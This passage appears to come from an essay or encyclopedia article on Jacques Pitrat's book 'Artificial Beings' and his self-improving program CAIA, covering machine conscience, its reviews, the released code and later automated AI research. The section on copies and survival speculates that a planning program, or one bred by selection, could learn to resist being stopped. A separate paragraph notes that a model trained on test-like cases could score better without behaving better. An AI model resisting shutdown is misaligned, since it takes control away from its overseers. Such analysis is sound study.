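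The two views are partly compatible, since the "limited guidelines" that Sullins mentions could be Sabah's fixed values, with editable rules below them. They differ on what should happen when experience seems to show that a guideline is wrong. Sabah would not let the machine change it, whereas Sullins's contrast with inviolable commandments suggests that Pitrat might. Pitrat devotes five pages of chapter 9 to changing one's conscience, and in his plan of the book he describes the subject as the difficulty of modifying it. That could mean the change is hard to make, or hard to make safely. Neither Sullins nor Sabah reports which Pitrat meant, or whether he thought any part of a conscience should be protected from change.

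Sabah's idea of delaying a dangerous operation is probably the most useful part of either proposal. A program that is about to break a principle could postpone the matter until a person can review it. CAIA would have had to wait a few weeks for the end of a life. Delaying by mistake wastes some time, but may do much less harm than granting permission by mistake. However, this works only where waiting is harmless, which is often not the case outside mathematics.

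### Training on written principles

Developers of language models now write down principles too. Anthropic, for example, has a "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should act and why. These principles are explicit in the sense that people can read and edit them. But training on the document changes the billions of numbers inside the model, where nobody can point to a particular principle. In the trained model, the principles are closer to what Pitrat calls implicit, and developers have to test whether the model has learned them.

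Such a test could mislead developers if they trained a model directly on similar cases, because the model's score might rise without any change in how it behaved elsewhere. This is one more reason to doubt that anyone can specify moral behavior completely in advance, a doubt Sullins attributes to Pitrat. Such training doesn't settle whether a machine should be able to edit its own principles, because the developers choose what to train it on.

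### Copies and survival

People have only one life in which to learn from their moral mistakes, but a program is easy to copy, and Sabah concludes that it is practically immortal. A researcher can put copies of a good system into very different situations, let them take risks, and learn from the ones that fail. If the copies differ slightly, their results show how much each difference matters. For instance, the researcher could make one copy of CAIA prefer easy tasks and another prefer important ones, then compare what they had achieved after a month.

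Comparing copies this way is an advantage for anyone designing a conscience, and it would help settle questions that are otherwise matters of taste. But the researcher still needs a standard for the comparison, and a month may be too short for slow drift to appear. Backups also protect only the program. An owner can restore a copy that ruins its own memory, but that doesn't help a person the copy has injured. CAIA could take risks freely because it was solving mathematical problems on a PC.

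Sullins gives another reason why a machine's conscience might differ from ours. Evolution left people with concerns about survival, reproduction and scarce goods, which often conflict with doing right. A machine doesn't inherit these concerns, so it may be able to consider actions that people would find too alien. Asimov's third law would give a robot a concern for survival by requiring it to protect itself.

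However, a machine may acquire something like a survival drive in other ways. A program cannot finish its tasks after someone has stopped it, so one that plans well enough might try to stay running even without fearing death. Selection could have a similar effect. Chapter 8 includes a section on genetic algorithms, which produce many variants of a solution, keep the best and combine them over many generations. If people select programs this way, they favor whatever raises the score, which could include a tendency to avoid being stopped.

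### Emotions and duties towards machines

Pitrat lists the importance of emotions among the problems related to conscience, and begins chapter 9 with them. In people, guilt and fear make a moral judgment hard to ignore. A program also needs some way to make its judgments affect its decisions. CAIA's ranking of tasks did this without emotion, because it determined what CAIA would do next. CAIA's work provides no evidence on whether a machine that had to make quick decisions among people could manage equally well without emotion.

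The longest section of chapter 9 is about a new human conscience for our relationships with artificial beings. Commentators on the book differ on what people might owe them. Sabah writes that machines can be regarded as slaves and can take great risks, because survival is not their essential value. Fox objects that an AI intelligent enough to follow Asimov's laws would be a slave if it had to obey any human, even when obeying meant losing its life. They disagree about whether such a machine has interests of its own. Nothing known about CAIA suggests that it had any, and Pitrat ended each of its lives when he had enough ideas for the next version. If a later machine did have interests, easy copying would make it difficult to say what people owed it. Stopping a program does not end it for good if someone keeps a copy, and a person who runs a thousand copies may have duties to every one of them.

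## How the book was received and how its claims have fared

*Artificial Beings* drew few reviews, and most people who have written about it knew Pitrat. Starynkevitch gave it nine out of ten in May 2009 on Slashdot, a technology news site. He disclosed that he knew the author, had proofread the draft and had once had access to the unpublished software. He recommended the book to readers who had enjoyed Daniel Dennett or Douglas Hofstadter, but warned that most AI and software researchers did not share its ideas. His original text, *Artificial Beings (conscious machine)*, submitted as basiles, summed up Pitrat's view as "Only AI systems could build AI!" The published version changed this to a claim about *Star Trek*-style AI. Readers commented mostly on Asimov's laws, free will and the soul, and hardly on CAIA.

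The second review, by Sullins, appeared in the journal *Industrial Robot* in 2010. Sullins thought the book's great strength was that Pitrat had a working system to discuss, and called the book "a solid addition" to the literature on artificial ethical systems. He read it as mainly a book about conscience, although Pitrat had aimed at neither conscience nor consciousness. Judged that way, the book looks weaker, because CAIA is a limited example of machine ethics and a much fuller one of a program that manages its own work.

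Sullins emphasizes rules that a machine edits for itself, but Pitrat himself had proposed a supervising module that would delay or forbid dangerous operations, of the kind Sabah later described. The proposal appeared in Pitrat's paper for the proceedings *Colloque Métaconnaissance de Berder, 19-21 septembre 2001* (2001), by Pitrat, Starynkevitch and colleagues.

The largest response came after Pitrat's death in October 2019. The French AI association held a day in his memory the following March, and Revue Ouverte d'Intelligence Artificielle published a special issue, *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, in 2022. It has 13 articles besides the introduction, three of them mainly about CAIA. Both editors had belonged to Pitrat's team, and many of the contributors had been his students. They recorded a lot about CAIA that might otherwise have been lost, but few people would attack his work in a memorial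 issue.

Prade and Haton (2022), who say they were Pitrat's colleagues and not his pupils, give a cool assessment in *L'œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*. They write that CAIA seems closer to a super version of ALICE, Laurière's constraint solver, than to a human brain. They take "consciousness" here to mean only the system's ability to examine how it works and learn from its failures. Pitrat could have accepted most of this, since he denied any likeness to human thinking, but on their reading the book's subtitle sounds much grander than its contents.

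Prade and Haton also help to explain why so few researchers read the book. Pitrat put his ideas straight into programs instead of developing formal theories, while much AI research from the 1980s onwards split into narrow technical subjects. Other researchers can use a theorem without knowing its author, but borrowing one part of CAIA is much harder. CAIA's treatment of symmetries may be an exception. Lucas considers it ahead of other work in some respects, and notes that most research on symmetries in such problems came after 2000.

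Pachet and Perrot describe Pitrat's work as "somewhat forgotten" in *Four figures of Parisian AI research and four questions to ask them*. They argue that it deserves another look because the idea of an artificial AI researcher, which once seemed unrealistic, is now taken seriously. For that idea they cite his 2008 report on CAIA, not the book.

### What outsiders could check

Pitrat built CAIA, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. In the 2008 report he compares the results of one CAIA life with those of human AI scientists, which is the nearest thing to an outside standard. But he made the comparison himself, and he doesn't name the problems or the scientists in the abstract. The report has had few readers. The open archive HAL, which added it in February 2022, had at one point recorded 34 downloads, although the report had also been on Pitrat's own website.

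Such a comparison is hard to make fair. CAIA might do well on a problem because Pitrat had improved its rules while working on similar ones. In his Berder paper, Pitrat raised this difficulty about AI in general, asking whether the intelligence of a system designed entirely by a researcher belongs to the system or the researcher. He also explained why researchers struggle to reproduce each other's results. A paper has no room for every experiment, so readers can rebuild a system's basic structure without knowing the values, or even the nature, of all its parameters. The same must apply to CAIA, a program of half a million lines.

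Pitrat's defence was that only its author can describe such a large system accurately. That is reasonable for description, but the person who knows best what a module is for may be badly placed to judge whether the program needed it. Testing that would mean running CAIA on new problems with and without MONITOR, the agent that monitors the solver, and comparing the results. Someone other than Pitrat would have to be able to operate the program, though they wouldn't need to understand every rule.

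Few people were well placed to check Pitrat's results. According to Baron and Grandbastien, he never co-authored papers with his doctoral students, so that they could publish their work alone. This was generous, but it meant that none of them shared responsibility for his results. Around 2000 he did ask Lucas to check a paper about his version of ALICE. Lucas, who had held a doctorate for ten years but still felt a little like Pitrat's student, found nothing to criticize and asked one technical question. He later noticed that Pitrat's account of CAIA doesn't give the exact problem that MALICE solves to find symmetries, so he had to guess part of what the notation allowed.

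CAIA's answers are much easier to check than its methods. It found 47 symmetries for the magic cube, which is correct because a cube has 48 rotations and reflections, one of which leaves everything in place. Anyone can also check the two solutions to the Saint-Exupéry problem with a calculator. It remains uncertain how much self-observation contributed to these results.

People could download a 2009 version of MALICE, and Quinqueton explains that users could watch it work on problems it had learned to solve. This showed them that the solver worked, but problems Pitrat had never seen would have been a better test.

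Pitrat knew that his kind of research was hard to evaluate. Baron and Grandbastien report that he asked how anyone could publish results about software that improves itself over several years. He thought a system like CAIA needed at least half of a researcher's time for many years, which current careers in public research do not allow. He also objected to conferences that accept a paper only if it meets every criterion, because this discourages risky and original work. He would have accepted a paper that was strong in one respect. That might have made it easier for him to publish, but others would still have had trouble checking his results. This is awkward because he considered AI an experimental science, in which other people normally repeat the important experiments.

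### The code and its successor

Starynkevitch came closest to examining Pitrat's work independently. In 2001 Pitrat gave him MACISTE, the system from which CAIA developed, and Starynkevitch spent about twenty hours on it. He confirmed one important claim, that MACISTE could regenerate all its own C code, about 139,000 lines, in six minutes.

He could also follow a simple case, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, from the rules to the finished program. The rules divide the larger number by the smaller. If the remainder is zero, the smaller number is the answer. If the remainder is one, the answer is one. Otherwise, the rules apply again to the smaller number and the remainder. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. MACISTE turned these rules into two C functions, a small example of the conversion of knowledge into procedures that Pitrat describes.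 In the second function, it replaced the repeated calls with a simple loop.

Starynkevitch made much less progress with the rest. He had no idea what another set, ALCTV, was for, although it was very small. He did not manage to study the parts he considered most important, including the solver, the monitoring and the compiler that turned rules into C. He wasn't sure that a full year's work would be enough to understand the system, and suggested that doing so might also require its earlier versions.

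In February 2016 Pitrat gave him CAIA itself. In *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat*, Starynkevitch and Chakravarti (2021) counted 3,834 C files with 514,950 lines. CAIA had generated them all and could do so again in half an hour. This supports Pitrat's statement that he wrote none of the C code. The number of lines is weaker evidence that CAIA was sophisticated, since a program can generate a lot of C from a few rules.

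With Pitrat's permission, Starynkevitch released the code under a free licence. Anyone can compile and start CAIA after a small repair for modern compilers, but doing much more is hard. The C code has very short names and no comments. The rules are not in any text file, so users have to list them through CAIA's sparse interface. CAIA keeps its data in 5,976 binary files, and Pitrat described their format only in handwritten notebooks that Starynkevitch merely glimpsed. CAIA could therefore read its own knowledge well enough to meet Pitrat's definition of consciousness, but that knowledge is much harder for other researchers to read, so they cannot easily verify the claim.

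Starynkevitch also began a successor, RefPerSys (Reflexive Persistent System), with volunteers. Pitrat had avoided black boxes, meaning outside software, as far as he could, but Starynkevitch wanted an AI system to use existing programs and to have declarative knowledge about how to use them well. In March 2020 he called the project early work in progress and still listed the rules and metarules as future work. CEA LIST's *the RefPerSys open source symbolic artificial intelligence system* (2021) reports that the project was looking for contributors and uses, and hoped to join a European consortium the following year.

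The RefPerSys project was still active in 2026. Its volunteers have clearly done a lot of work, as the code repository lists 6,582 commits, or recorded changes. But its stated aim is still to become a symbolic AI system or inference engine, such as a better alternative to CLIPS, an established program for running rules. That is a more modest aim than building an artificial scientist, and the project does not yet show whether someone else could repeat what CAIA did.

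### AI that helps to build AI

Pitrat's forecast has fared better than his program. In a 1995 article that Porcheron quotes, he predicted that people would gather enough metaknowledge for AI systems to start improving themselves. Progress would be slow at first, but each advance would speed up the next, until AI did most of the work of building its own final form. He thought this was a long way off. In 2015, after 55 years in AI, he wrote that he didn't have another 55 to finish the work and hoped other researchers would continue "this extremely difficult task".

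By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. According to UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), one such paper passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. Workshop review is not the hardest test, but it gave the system outside reviewers, which CAIA never had. The researchers also built an automated reviewer whose scores were similar to human reviewers' scores. CAIA also had to judge its own results, but it used rules that Pitrat could read.

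Pitrat had identified fairly precisely which part of the work a machine could take over. His Berder paper describes the development of Rolling Stone, a program by Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer for the puzzle Sokoban, in which the player pushes stones through a maze to their targets. The first version solved none of 90 test problems. Recognizing positions it had already seen brought the number to 5. Preferring to keep pushing the same stone lowered it to 4, but the researchers kept this change because the idea seemed sound, and later confirmed that it helped. Treating a series of pushes as one move raised the total to 17. The total later rose from 24 to 48 when the program learned which arrangements of stones made a solution impossible, and the final version solved 57.

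Pitrat turned each step into a general principle that a program could use, such as keeping a sound change despite a small drop in performance and testing it again later. He argued that a machine could do much of this work, and more patiently than people. The AI research systems of 2026 do similar work, and they too are easiest to trust when there is a score to improve.

However, they do it with trained neural networks rather than the declarative metaknowledge that Pitrat spent decades writing. Nobody had to find the minimum metaknowledge needed to start a bootstrap. People built the first useful language models by training large networks on huge amounts of text, mostly without help from artificial AI researchers. This counts against Pitrat's doubt that human intelligence alone could get far enough. Pitrat also used no expensive computing after 2000 and ran CAIA on a small computer at home,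 whereas The AI Scientist's papers improve with better models or more computing power.

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, starting with only the rules of Go, improved itself by self-play until it was the world's best player. Porcheron sees it as an application of Pitrat's ideas by other means. Prade and Haton make a similar connection with Introspect, a program that Tristan Cazenave wrote for his thesis under Pitrat in 1996. Introspect learned Go by observing itself, though its approach was quite different from that of the later Go programs.

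Pitrat expected progress to start slowly and then accelerate, which is roughly what happened, but he placed the result in a distant future, and it began to arrive within seven years of his death. In 2022 Quinqueton still suspected that the dominance of deep learning was a temporary effect of the demand for quick results. That is harder to believe now that neural networks do some of the research that Pitrat designed CAIA to do.

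Pachet and Perrot leave open whether metaknowledge might be "soluble" in the architecture of a neural network, so that a system could have it without storing it separately. A network that chooses a sensible method for a new problem presumably has something like metaknowledge, but nobody can list it rule by rule, as Porcheron could list his 500 metarules.
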